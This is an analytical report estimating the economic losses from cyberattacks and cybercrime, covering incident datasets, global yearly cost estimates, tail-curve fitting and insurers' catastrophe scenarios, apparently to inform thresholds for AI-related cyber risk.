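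In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Johansmeyer includes the outage because its economic effects resemble those of an attack. That makes sense for studying how much damage can follow when one widely used product fails everywhere at once. But any base rate for attacks should exclude the outage, because no attacker caused it.

The cost of the CrowdStrike outage is also less certain than the dataset suggests. The analytics firm Cyence estimated $1 billion to $3 billion, with $1.7 billion as its best guess, while its rival Parametrix estimated $5.4 billion. Estimates of the insured loss ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion. If insurance covers about a tenth of such losses, as one study suggests, an insured loss of $500 million would mean a total of about $5 billion, close to Parametrix's figure. Johansmeyer rejects this because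 losses in the other recent events did not go far beyond what was insured, and because $5.4 billion would make CrowdStrike costlier than WannaCry. But the $4 billion figure for WannaCry has no published calculation behind it, so it is a poor standard for judging other estimates.

### Jaguar Land Rover and what the rule leaves out

In August 2025 hackers broke into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and stopped its assembly lines. Production in Britain fell by nearly 5,000 vehicles a week, and ITPro reports a modelled weekly loss of £108 million in fixed costs and lost profit. The company has nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands more further down the supply chain, and its dealers lost sales too. According to Computer Weekly, the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that rates cyber incidents, put the cost to the economy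 at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) gives the cost as about $2.5 billion.

That is more than the dataset's figure for any of the four events of 2023 and 2024. Yet Jaguar Land Rover isn't in the dataset, which runs to 2025 but has no entry later than 2024. The hackers broke into only one company, which would exclude the attack on one reading of the rule. But the same is true of Change Healthcare and CDK, which the dataset includes because so many customers depended on them. Suppliers that lose their main buyer are victims in much the same way as dealers that lose their software. By that logic, Jaguar Land Rover belongs on the $1 billion step. Removing CrowdStrike and adding Jaguar Land Rover keeps the count there at twelve.

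Equifax is different because nearly all of the loss fell on one company, so a study of widespread attacks is right to exclude it. But some thresholds, including the one in California's AI law, concern the total damage from a single incident, however many organisations share it. An analyst judging such a threshold should include Equifax and look for other single-company losses of more than $1 billion, which Johansmeyer had no reason to collect.

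A future worm that infects ten times as many companies as an earlier one could do roughly ten times the damage, but the loss from an attack on one carmaker is limited by the size of the company and its supply chain.

It is too early to count losses for 2026, so the year should be treated as incomplete rather than as a year with no large losses. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, covers attacks on FIFA and on the US Air Force's main cloud platform that came to light in November. That same month, a cyber incident made Britain's welfare department take its online benefits and pensions services offline, which disrupted access for millions of people. None of these incidents can be placed on the severity ladder without an estimate of the loss, because prominence is a poor guide to cost.

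### Why most incident databases can't help

Many databases cover more than these 24 events, but they are often little help in measuring harm. *Cyber risk and cybersecurity* (Cremer, Sheehan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 255 studies that used cyber datasets. Many of these datasets are recordings of network traffic for training software to recognise intrusions, and contain no information about harm. Others list breaches that companies had to report, but Cremer and colleagues note that their economic impact is usually unclear.

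The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American non-profit, collects breach reports from state agencies and the federal health department. Researchers often use its data, which are good for some questions, such as which industries report the most breaches. It measures a breach's size by the number of people whose data were exposed. In the first half of 2026 it recorded 343 million exposures, nearly 80% of them from one breach, at the education platform Canvas. The Canvas figure of 275 million people was the attackers' unverified claim, and public filings confirmed about 18,400.

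The high MOVEit estimates multiply the number of records by $165. Applied to Canvas, that formula gives $45 billion using the attackers' claimed number of records, which would make it the third costliest attack in history, and $3 million using the confirmed number. The filings are surely incomplete, since there were only 15 and Canvas serves more than 8,000 institutions, but a database consistent with both estimates can't be used to rank an attack by cost.

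Such counts are hard to interpret even as a measure of frequency. The Clearinghouse found 16% fewer breach reports in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while the insurer Travelers found about 40% more organisations named on ransomware gangs' websites over the first nine months. Both counts are incomplete, because only 21 states publish the breach reports they receive and the gangs' sites mostly name victims that refused to pay. Stevenson quotes several specialists who warn against calling 2026 a record year on this sort of evidence.

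SAS OpRisk Global Data, a commercial database of companies' operational losses, comes closer because it records how much money was lost. One study drew 994 cyber losses from it. But it lists losses by individual firm, so the damage from a single worm would be spread across many entries that someone would have to match up. It is better suited to estimating what a typical incident costs a bank than how often a single attack causes $10 billion in damage worldwide.

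To answer that question, a database needs a cost estimate for each event, a way of grouping the victims of one attack, and a rule for inclusion that doesn't depend on press attention. The Cyber Monitoring Centre has come closest to meeting these requirements. According to SC Media UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*, an event qualifies if it could cost more than £100 million, it affects several organisations, and there is enough information to assess it. The Centre treated the 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event, costing £270 million to £440 million. That event would be too small for Johansmeyer's dataset.

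The Centre also explains how its analysts reach their totals. They add up separate costs, including lost business, incident response, rebuilding IT systems and supply chain interruptions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Computer Weekly reports that four to six people, led by two actuaries, worked full time for over a month on Jaguar Land Rover, using public data. None of the 2003 worms received nearly as much attention. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, urges the United States and other countries to copy the model. So far the Centre covers only Britain, and it had rated only two events by the end of 2025.

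## Estimating the yearly total of ordinary cybercrime

Very few cybercrimes come near the $800 million cut-off in Johansmeyer's dataset. Most are frauds that cost someone a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, or break-ins that interrupt a small firm's work for some days. But there are so many that together they probably cost more than the catastrophes. The 24 events in the dataset cost $356 billion over 27 years, or about $13 billion a year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

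If ordinary cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, it exceeds the combined cost of the 24 events in less than nine months. At $100 billion a year, it takes a little under four years. The comparison is rough because the yearly total includes spending on defence and the catastrophe figures don't. Excluding that spending, the yearly total is about $400 billion, still more than the 24 events combined.

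So an AI model that made fraud slightly more profitable could do as much damage in a year as NotPetya did.

### What the total includes

Lukosiute and her colleagues at GovAI count both attacks on computers and data, such as ransomware, and older crimes, mostly fraud, that criminals now commit with the help of technology. For both, they try to measure the money that victims lose to criminals, the cost of responding to incidents and the cost of defence. They leave out most indirect costs, such as lost sales, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, because estimates of these depend too much on judgement. This is a large omission, since profits lost by customers of the firms NotPetya hit made up about four fifths of the best academic estimate of that attack's cost.

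Lukosiute and colleagues began by reviewing 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Only seven were published totals. They made the other 20 themselves, as rough calculations from other people's data, including crime reports, victim surveys, payments into criminals' cryptocurrency wallets and scam workers' earnings.

An ideal estimate would multiply the number of potential victims of each type of crime by the share who become victims in a year and by the average loss, then add up the results. Every existing method gets at least one of these three numbers wrong. For instance, cryptocurrency payments cover an unknown share of crime, and incident databases mostly contain expensive incidents, so their average losses are too high.

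The worst results came from RAND's 2018 models, which gave totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two don't account for the probability of an attack, so they show what the world could lose if every attack succeeded. The third, equal to about 22% of the world's output, comes from applying the losses of companies in a database of about 900 costly incidents to whole industries. RAND didn't intend any of the three to measure actual losses.

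### From two surveys to a world total

Victim surveys avoid some of these problems, because researchers can ask a random sample of people whether they lost money, including people who never told the police. Lukosiute and colleagues chose a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, published in 2025, and a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults by Breen, Herley and Redmiles. American data on businesses are poor. An economist at NIST, the US standards agency, found no sample of business losses larger than one from 2005.

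In the British survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files, and their most disruptive incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying these three figures and converting to dollars gives an average of about $726 per business, including those that lost nothing. The American survey covered six crimes, including card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived, and the average loss was $49 per adult.

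| Step | Businesses | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss in the survey | $726 | $49 |
| Adjustment for what the survey missed | × 3 for other incidents | ÷ 0.30 for other crimes |
| Inflation | None | × 1.25 |
| Number of businesses or adults | × 1.43 million | × 267 million |
| Public sector | × 1.8 | None |
| National total | $5.6 billion (UK) | $55 billion (US) |
| World output relative to the country's | × 32 | × 3.8 |
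| World total | $179 billion | $207 billion |

Lukosiute and colleagues rounded each total to $200 billion. To estimate spending on defence, they started with worldwide security spending in 2024, which three market research firms estimated at between $155 billion and $244 billion, and chose a figure of $200 billion. Some of that pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes. They had no data on the split, so they assumed that half was for defence. That adds $100 billion and brings the total to $500 billion.

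Lukosiute and colleagues also chose the confidence interval by judgement. They didn't derive it from the surveys' sampling error, which would be only a small part of the uncertainty. The multiplier of three in the business column has a much larger effect. The survey recorded the cost of only the worst incident, and the average affected business had about 20 in the year. The business total would be $60 billion if only the worst incident were costly, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally bad. Lukosiute and colleagues chose a multiplier near the low end of this range because one bad incident usually accounts for much of a firm's yearly loss. That is reasonable, but a multiplier of two or five would be just as reasonable.

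The formula for the individual column divides by 30%, which is about the share of cybercrimes against individuals that the six crimes made up in the FBI data Breen and colleagues used. But Lukosiute and colleagues report that this share had fallen to 14% by 2024, and they list 14% among their inputs. Using 14% would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the overall total to more than $700 billion, which is still inside their interval.

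### Why other totals are so different

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints in 2025, with losses of almost $20.9 billion, according to CyberScoop. Those losses are about 4% of the GovAI total, but they include only what victims reported, and most of those victims were American.

The FBI figure is an especially poor measure of losses from hacking. It includes $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud in 2025 but only $435 million lost to data breaches. The ransomware total was $32.3 million, from more than 3,600 complaints, and Security Point Break (2026) notes that many victims leave out downtime and the cost of repairs. One law firm's ransom in 2026 was $19 million, more than half the FBI's ransomware total.

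Lukosiute and colleagues estimate the world total by assuming that victims report 10% of losses and that the rest of the world loses the same share of its output as the United States. The $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024 then implies about $630 billion worldwide, or $70 billion if victims report 90% of losses. The same calculation with the 2025 figure gives $794 billion at 10% reporting and $88 billion at 90%. Nobody knows the true reporting rate, but people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, so multiplying reported losses by ten may overstate the total.

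Estimates for the United States alone vary for the same reason. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) starts from the FBI's data and reaches a total about seven times as large. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects its own fraud reports, put the true cost of consumer fraud in 2024 at up to $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* reports that this figure is based on reporting rates of 2% to 6.7%. Older adults reported losing about $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimated their true loss at $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method. In *'What a fool I was'* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026), a US official said the government has neither an overall estimate of scam losses nor a common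 definition of a scam.

The most widely quoted figure, $10.5 trillion a year, is a prediction for 2025 from Cybersecurity Ventures, a publisher of cybercrime forecasts. Cybersecurity Ventures (2026) explains that the figure has been "compounding upward" from $3 trillion in 2015 and $6 trillion in 2021. *McAfee vastly underestimates the cost of cybercrime* gives a growth rate of 15% a year, which does turn $6 trillion into $10.5 trillion in four years. The accuracy of the 2025 figure therefore depends on that of the 2015 figure, and no later measurement of losses could have corrected it.

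*Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) also uses a much broader definition, which includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, reputational harm and "other factors". A broader definition could explain a total several times larger than GovAI's, but $10.5 trillion is 21 times larger and roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year, so analysts shouldn't use it as a baseline.

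An older estimate, by the security company McAfee and the think tank CSIS, is closer to GovAI's. Internet Society's *The Cost of Cybercrime* gives it as $600 billion a year, or 0.8% of world output. The agreement is mildly reassuring at best, because in 2009 McAfee publicised a figure of $1 trillion that SecurityWeek traces to an extrapolation from an average loss per company.

### How much the weak points matter

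Most of the $500 billion is extrapolated from two rich countries. Britain accounts for only 3% of the business total, and the United States for about a quarter of the individual total. Scaling by economic output adjusts for poorer countries having less to steal, but not for other reasons criminals may prefer some countries. Lukosiute and colleagues cite the security firm Kaspersky's finding that ransomware is less common in Russia and its neighbours, probably because many of the gangs are based there. If the rest of the world lost half as much relative to output as Britain and America do, the total would drop to about $320 billion, though changing some of the other assumptions would move it more.

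Self-reported losses are a bigger worry. The researchers Florêncio and Herley, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012), imagine a survey of 5,000 people scaled up to a population of 200 million. Each reported dollar becomes $40,000, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 adds $1 billion to the estimate. Nobody can report a negative loss, so no error in the other direction can cancel it out.

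The American survey that GovAI uses, which Herley later co-wrote, has the same problem. Each dollar that one of its 10,000 respondents reported losing adds roughly $420,000 to the world total, so a false report of a $25,000 loss would add more than $10 billion. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49 average loss, but only about 1.1% of respondents, or around 110 people, said they had lost money to it. Their answers account for about $160 billion of the estimate.

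Some of those people presumably got their money back, but a refund usually moves the loss to the bank, so counting refunded losses doesn't inflate the total much. Stopping a payment before the criminals collect it does reduce the loss, and the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts it handled in 2025.

The estimate for businesses may instead be too low. Fewer than 80 of the firms that gave cost figures had 250 or more employees, and a sample that small can easily miss rare, enormous losses. The survey implies that British businesses lose about £2.4 billion a year, before scaling to the public sector and the world. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone cost £1.9 billion, though much of that was lost output of the kind GovAI leaves out.

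The consultancy KPMG's estimate for British businesses is six times as high, at £14.7 billion a year. The UK government's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) gives an average cost of almost £195,000 per significant attack, which implies about 75,000 such attacks a year. GovAI's inputs imply that about 98,000 businesses suffer a bad outcome. The two estimates therefore assume roughly similar rates of harm, and nearly all of the gap comes from the average cost. KPMG took its costs from mainly American data and left out incidents below £500, so its average may be too high for Britain. Scaled to the world, KPMG's total would be about $600 billion a year for businesses alone.

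Whether an estimate of cybercrime should include fraud depends on the risk being assessed. Lukosiute and colleagues include it partly because criminals use stolen data to commit fraud, so some of the harm from a data breach falls on individuals months later. That link looks weak in Britain, where research for the government attributes only about 8% of the cost of fraud to data breaches. If the same share held worldwide, data breaches would account for about $16 billion of the $200 billion that individuals lose to fraud. An assessment of a model's ability to write exploits should therefore leave out most of the fraud. But a model that can hold a convincing conversation with thousands of victims at once could increase fraud without any hacking, and the fraud figure is the relevant one for that risk.

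Defence spending is the easiest part of the total to remove. It is a real cost of crime, because firms would otherwise spend the money on something else. But it isn't damage from attacks, and that damage may fall as defence spending rises. An analyst estimating the harm attackers do should use $400 billion.

### What a 20% rise would add

At $500 billion a year, a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, a 2% rise $10 billion, and a 0.2% rise $1 billion. These amounts change a great deal at the two ends of the interval.

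| Rise in cybercrime | If the total is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 2% | $2 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |

Cybercrime would have to double to add $100 billion to the yearly total under the low estimate, but would only have to rise by 10% under the high one. These totals don't belong on the severity ladder, but a developer could use them when setting a threshold for cumulative harm.

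The 20% increase also has to apply to the whole total, including defence spending, to add $100 billion. If AI increased only what attackers take and destroy, those losses would have to rise by 25% to add the same amount. If it increased only business losses, they would have to rise by 50%.

A rise of 20% would be very hard to see in the data. The FBI's total grew by 26% in 2025, and the complaints don't show how much of that came from AI, more ordinary crime or more victims reporting it. The Consumer Federation of America attributes $6.3 billion of American losses in 2025 to AI-enabled fraud, but some of those frauds would have happened without AI. The British survey's results also change from year to year. Solicitors Journal's *Cyber security breaches affecting UK businesses* reports that the share of businesses reporting a breach fell from 50% to 43% in one year and then stayed there. With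 everything else unchanged, that fall would have lowered GovAI's business total by 14%.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect to detect AI's effect from the yearly total. They suggest watching for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals discussing AI tools on their forums, and changes in the number of workers at scam operations. A panel of experts could use these signs to judge whether a given type of crime had grown by, say, 20%.

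## Fitting the extreme end of the loss distribution

No cyberattack on record has cost $100 billion, so analysts can't estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Instead, they usually fit a curve to the largest recorded losses and extend it to larger ones. The estimated chance of a $100 billion loss varies more than fifteenfold depending on how they fit the curve. All of these curves also describe losses at single firms better than losses from a worm, which can spread to many firms.

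### What the loss databases record

Insurers have the best records of what incidents cost, but they seldom share them, so most researchers use commercial databases. One of the largest belongs to Advisen, which sells data to insurers and collects incidents from news reports, regulators and state breach notices. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang et al., 2022) analysed Advisen's 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020. Only 4,667 of them (3.5%) had a known loss.

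Companies that fear for their reputation keep incidents quiet, and disclosure rules outside the United States often let them. American organisations account for 83% of the events and the European Union for less than 3%. The number of events seems to fall after 2016, but Shevchenko and colleagues attribute this to late reporting. The data stop in 2020, so they can't show whether large losses have become more common since.

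Many of the 4,667 losses have little to do with hacking. About 41% come from a category for using or publishing people's personal information without permission, and another 107 come from IT errors. Extortion, which includes ransomware, accounts for only 137 losses, averaging $520,000. Only 12 losses are in the two categories for incidents that hit many organisations or people at once.

Insurance claims have an advantage over such a database because insurers also know how many of their customers had no loss. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, value a survey of the French market for this reason, although it covers only policies sold through brokers and so misses most small firms. Claims in the survey came to 167% of premiums. Without four of the 182 claims, the figure would have been 85%, so those four made up about half of the total amount.

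### Fitting a curve above a cut-off

Small losses vastly outnumber large ones, so a curve fitted to all of them mostly describes the small ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large values, gets round this by ignoring every loss below a high cut-off. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed the cut-off come close to one standard shape, the generalised Pareto distribution. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, apply it to cyber losses. Under this distribution, the chance that a loss already above the cut-off exceeds it by more than y dollars is

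(1 + y/s)^(−α)

where s is a scale in dollars and α is the tail index. The analyst picks the cut-off, and a computer then finds the values of s and α that make the observed losses most likely.

Suppose the cut-off and the scale are both $10 million. A loss above the cut-off then has a 1% chance of exceeding $100 million if the tail index is 2, a 10% chance if it is 1, and a 32% chance if it is 0.5.

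A tail index of 1 or below makes the theoretical mean infinite. With an index of 1, losses on each step of the severity ladder are ten times larger than on the step below but a tenth as likely. Every step therefore adds the same amount to the mean, which grows without limit as steps are added. With an index of 0.5, each step adds about three times as much as the one before. With an index of 2, each step adds only a tenth as much as the one before, so the mean is finite.

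Actual losses are always finite, so in practice an infinite mean is a sign that the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones, because that average jumps whenever a new record loss arrives. Lopez and colleagues point out that neither an insurer nor its reinsurer can then calculate a premium to cover its expected losses. Their notation can confuse readers because their tail index is one divided by α, so the mean is infinite when the index is above 1.

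The Hill estimator is a quicker way to find α. The analyst takes the k largest losses, divides each by the next largest loss after them, and averages the natural logarithms of the results. The tail index is one divided by that average. In symbols, with x₁ as the largest loss,

1/α = (1/k) × [ln(x₁/xₖ₊₁) + ln(x₂/xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(xₖ/xₖ₊₁)]

In the earlier example of ten invented attacks, the four largest losses were $9 billion, $500 million, $200 million and $90 million. With k = 3, we divide each of the top three losses by the fourth and take logarithms, which gives 4.61, 1.71 and 0.80. Their average is 2.37, so the tail index is 0.42. With so few losses, the estimate depends heavily on a single attack. If the worst attack had cost $900 million instead of $9 billion, the index would be 0.62.

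The hardest part is choosing a cut-off high enough that the index doesn't describe ordinary losses but low enough that more than a handful of losses remain. Analysts often try several cut-offs and look for a range over which the index stays steady. Malavasi and colleagues, who had 3,792 losses from the Advisen database, fitted their Pareto curves using the lowest cut-off at which a statistical test did not reject the generalised Pareto shape. For malicious data breaches the cut-off was about $26,000, which kept 619 of 719 losses. Several other categories needed no cut-off.

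Their Hill estimates of the tail index were mostly below 0.5 across incident types, industries and a range of cut-offs. They concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean. An index that low probably reflects losses of thousands or a few million dollars more than catastrophes. The study by Shevchenko and colleagues does not independently confirm the finding, because the two teams overlap and used the same database.

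Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found a finite mean loss in more than 200,000 records of complaints to the Gendarmerie, which polices rural France and the outskirts of its cities. Those complaints came from individuals and companies, many of them small, which have less to lose than the firms that make the news, so both results could be right for the victims they cover.

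### Extending the curve to $100 billion

Shevchenko and colleagues found that 5% of the 4,667 losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. The share of losses above the threshold falls by a factor of 3.6 as the threshold rises from $10 million to $100 million. The tail index over that range is the base-10 logarithm of 3.6, or about 0.55. From $100 million to $1 billion, the share falls by a factor of 8.2, which gives an index of about 0.92.

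The table extends each slope from the $1 billion point. The last column uses another curve, a lognormal, that Shevchenko and colleagues fitted to all the losses. A lognormal looks like a bell curve when each step along the axis multiplies the loss by ten. Its median of $108,000 and 95th percentile of $20.2 million determine the whole curve.

| Loss larger than | Recorded share | Index of 0.55 | Index of 0.92 | Lognormal |
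|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | – | – | 7.7% |
| $100 million | 1.4% | – | – | 1.6% |
| $1 billion | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| $10 billion | – | 0.048% | 0.021% | 0.016% |
| $100 billion | – | 0.013% | 0.0025% | 0.0008% |

The index of 0.55 is the least credible of the three, because the slope has already steepened by the time losses reach $1 billion. On the lognormal curve it keeps steepening, with an index of about 0.7 between $10 million and $100 million, 0.9 between $100 million and $1 billion, and more than 1 above that. The lognormal has a finite mean, but anyone who looked only at losses below $1 billion would conclude that it was infinite. Whether the mean is infinite therefore depends on losses larger than almost any in the data.

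These percentages apply only to the 4,667 events with a known loss. For those events, 0.013% gives 0.6 expected losses of more than $100 billion between 2008 and 2020, and the lognormal gives 0.04. The absence of any such loss therefore does little to show which curve is right. Applying 0.013% to all 132,126 events would wrongly give about 17 expected losses.

None of the three columns is a forecast. The 0.17% is about eight events, and by chance it could easily have been four or fifteen. With four, the index over the last step would have been 1.2, and extending that slope gives a share above $100 billion of 0.0003%. With fifteen, the index would have been 0.6 and the share 0.017%, more than fifty times higher.

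The averages and spreads that Shevchenko and colleagues publish for each category also imply that no loss in the database was much above $5 billion. Reaching $100 billion means extending the curve to about twenty times the largest observation. A single firm's losses can't follow a straight line that far, because its owners can't lose more than the firm is worth, and few firms are worth $100 billion.

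A widespread attack has no such limit, but a database that lists losses firm by firm contains almost no information about how often such attacks happen. Using the 24 widespread attacks since 1998 doesn't help much, because the index between $1 billion and $10 billion depends heavily on how many of them reached $10 billion. It is about 0.3 if ten did and about 1.3 if only one did.

### How insurers model losses that many firms share

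Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. If the only losses instead come from a worm that hits all 10,000 customers once a century, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays $10 billion in the year the worm hits. Standard actuarial models assume that losses are independent, so insurers need other models for events like the worm.

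*Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023) describes three kinds of model. Some modellers keep the statistical approach but add correlations between firms that, for example, use the same software. Others borrow from epidemiology and simulate malware spreading from firm to firm. Insurers mostly favour models in which experts write scenarios, such as the failure of a big cloud provider, and judge how likely each one is and what it would cost. A few specialist vendors sell models of this last kind, and Pain reports three vendors' estimates for the world's cyber insurance policies.

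| Insured loss with a yearly chance of | CyberCube | Guidewire-Cyence | Moody's RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $24 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| 1 in 200 | $33 billion | $26 billion | $16 billion |

The vendors disagree about the shape of the tail as well as the size of the losses. Between the two rows, CyberCube's loss rises by less than 40%, which implies a tail index of about 4, while the Moody's RMS loss more than doubles, which implies about 1.4. Both indices are well above those from the Advisen data, meaning thinner tails. Some of that difference is expected, because insurers cap what they pay on each policy.

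An analyst has to convert these figures to economic losses to place them on the severity ladder. Insurance covered about $3 billion of NotPetya's $10 billion in losses, or 30%, and one estimate of the insured share for such events in general is 10%. At those shares, the 1-in-200-year attack would cost the economy between about $50 billion and $330 billion. The result depends more on the insured share than on the choice of vendor. The 30% share may be too high here, because most of the NotPetya payments came from property policies, which the vendors' figures largely leave out.

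The vendors keep much of their method private, but *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) describes a model that the insurers Beazley and Munich Re built with the broker Gallagher Re. In its worm scenario, the malware has to get into a firm, gain privileges, spread through the network and do damage. The modellers estimate the share of firms at which each step succeeds, then multiply the four shares. About 6% of firms would suffer an outage if each share were 50%, and 13% if each were 60%, so a small change in the modellers' judgement about each step roughly doubles the estimated loss.

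For each firm that suffers an outage, the model multiplies daily revenue by the share of revenue lost, the profit margin and the number of days, then adds fixed costs for investigation and recovery. It also includes smaller losses at firms that stopped the malware partway and at firms that depend on a victim. The worm would cost insurers about $35 billion, or 247% of a year's cyber premiums. A malicious update to widely used software would cost them $28 billion, and an attack on industries that rely on automated equipment $13 billion. Georgiou says the inputs are deliberately close to the upper limit of what the team thought technically possible, and nobody can objectively assign the scenarios a probability.

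### The Lloyd's scenarios

Lloyd's of London, working with the University of Cambridge, built scenarios with far larger losses. In the blackout scenario in Lloyd's (2015), hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. The hackers damage 50 generators to cause the blackout, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Top $1 Trillion in Damage*. The attack costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers pay only $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion of that.

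*Business Blackout Appendix 2* (Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2015) explains some of the steps behind the loss estimates. In the three versions of the scenario, the affected regions lose 13.5%, 28.9% or 49.4% of the electricity they could generate in 30 days. These regions produce $4.97 trillion a year, about a third of US output. If output fell only in proportion to the electricity lost, the mildest version would cost about $56 billion. The published figure is $243 billion, more than four times as high, presumably because of the knock-on effects that Lloyd's describes, including closed ports, failing water pumps and disrupted transport. Most of the estimated loss therefore depends on how the economy reacts to the blackout.

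Lloyd's did not give this scenario a precise probability. It called the attack unlikely but put this class of events "well within the benchmark return period of 1:200 years", which suggests a chance of more than 0.5% a year. The appendix calculates how often large power cuts occur, using 1,102 past outages, but some of its data can't be right. It lists a thunderstorm in July 2012 that cut 320,000 megawatts in one region, although it puts peak demand in that region and its neighbour together at about 190,000 megawatts. Even if the data were correct, past storms and equipment failures would be weak evidence about how often hackers will succeed.

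Lloyd's (2023) published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three versions, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's assumes a severe shock in the first year and a full recovery by the third. The same page gives two good reasons to doubt the scenario. Most payment firms run their own software with few common dependencies, and they routinely deal with outages and corrupted data. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes Lloyd's as saying that such attacks "have never been seen".

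This time Lloyd's gave probabilities of 3.32% for the mildest version, 0.50% for the middle one and 0.12% for the most extreme. It describes them as chances over the next five years, but it also equates 3.32% with a 1-in-30-year event, which is correct only if the chance is yearly. Lloyd's puts the expected loss at $140 billion. If that is per year, this one type of attack has an expected loss more than ten times the $13 billion a year that all recorded widespread attacks together have averaged since 1998. If it covers five years, the expected loss is $28 billion a year, still about twice the recorded average.

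### What the models add to the record

Supporters of these models argue that past losses leave out what insurers need to know, such as what would happen if a cloud provider failed at the worst moment, or what the SolarWinds hackers could have done had they wanted sabotage rather than information. Shevchenko and colleagues, who fit curves to past losses, accept part of this argument. They call estimates from historical losses backward-looking and see a strong need for scenario analysis alongside them.

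Nobody can test the results. Johansmeyer (2024), in *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role in Closing the Cyber Insurance Protection Gap*, interviewed four people at modelling companies and one who had left the business. All five said they had no relevant past event to work from and had to extrapolate. The former employee found the models "too divergent" and wondered whether anyone knew any part of the risk reasonably well. The modellers complained that insurers withhold the claims data that would improve the models and then refuse to believe the output, and one modeller said the models were being "scapegoated".

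The vendors' estimates have moved closer together over the years. Simon Heather of Gallagher Re, in a contribution to Pain's report, attributes this partly to vendors adjusting their models to match the insurance market's views. One vendor said that changes in its largest loss estimates reflected market sentiment. Agreement that arises this way is not evidence that the models are accurate. Insurers seem to know this, because most of the eleven that Pain polled made only partial or ad hoc use of such models when setting prices.

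The critics are right about the probabilities, because a 1-in-200-year figure from one of these models is an expert opinion. The severity estimates are more useful, at least when the modellers publish their inputs, as Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re did. Anyone who doubts the $35 billion estimate for the worm can change the length of the outages or the share of firms infected and recalculate the loss. An analyst can also work backwards from a $100 billion loss to how many firms would have to stop working, and for how long, then ask whether any known attack method could do that. The $3.5 trillion figure is much harder to use this way, because so much of it depends on how the world economy would respond to something that has never happened.

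Recent insured losses are far smaller than the modelled ones. NotPetya remains the largest, at about $3 billion. SolarWinds may have reached 18,000 companies but cost insurers only about $90 million. MOVEit cost them roughly $700 million, and the CrowdStrike outage is estimated to have cost them at most $1.5 billion. Even NotPetya's loss is only about half of the lowest vendor estimate for a 1-in-50-year loss, which is $6 billion. Lopez and colleagues call the effect of such episodes on insurers relatively moderate so far.

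That is weak evidence against the most alarming models, because a 1-in-50-year loss has about a 60% chance of not happening in any given 25 years. Premiums for cyber insurance also grew more than tenfold in the decade to 2022, so insurers now have much more at stake, and a repeat of NotPetya would probably cost them more today. Their worst recent years, 2020 and 2021, came from a surge in ransomware claims, not a single catastrophic attack.

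## Checking the record of physical damage, deaths and state operations

An attack that stops a town's water for an afternoon or kills a single patient costs too little to appear in any dataset of large losses. But the disasters people fear most from hacking, such as a long winter blackout or an explosion at a chemical plant, would be much larger attacks of the same kind. An analyst therefore has to look for the smaller cases outside those datasets.

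### Attacks with physical effects

The table lists the best-documented attacks in which hackers interfered with physical equipment. It leaves out cases like Colonial Pipeline, where ransomware hit the office computers and the company itself shut down the pipeline.

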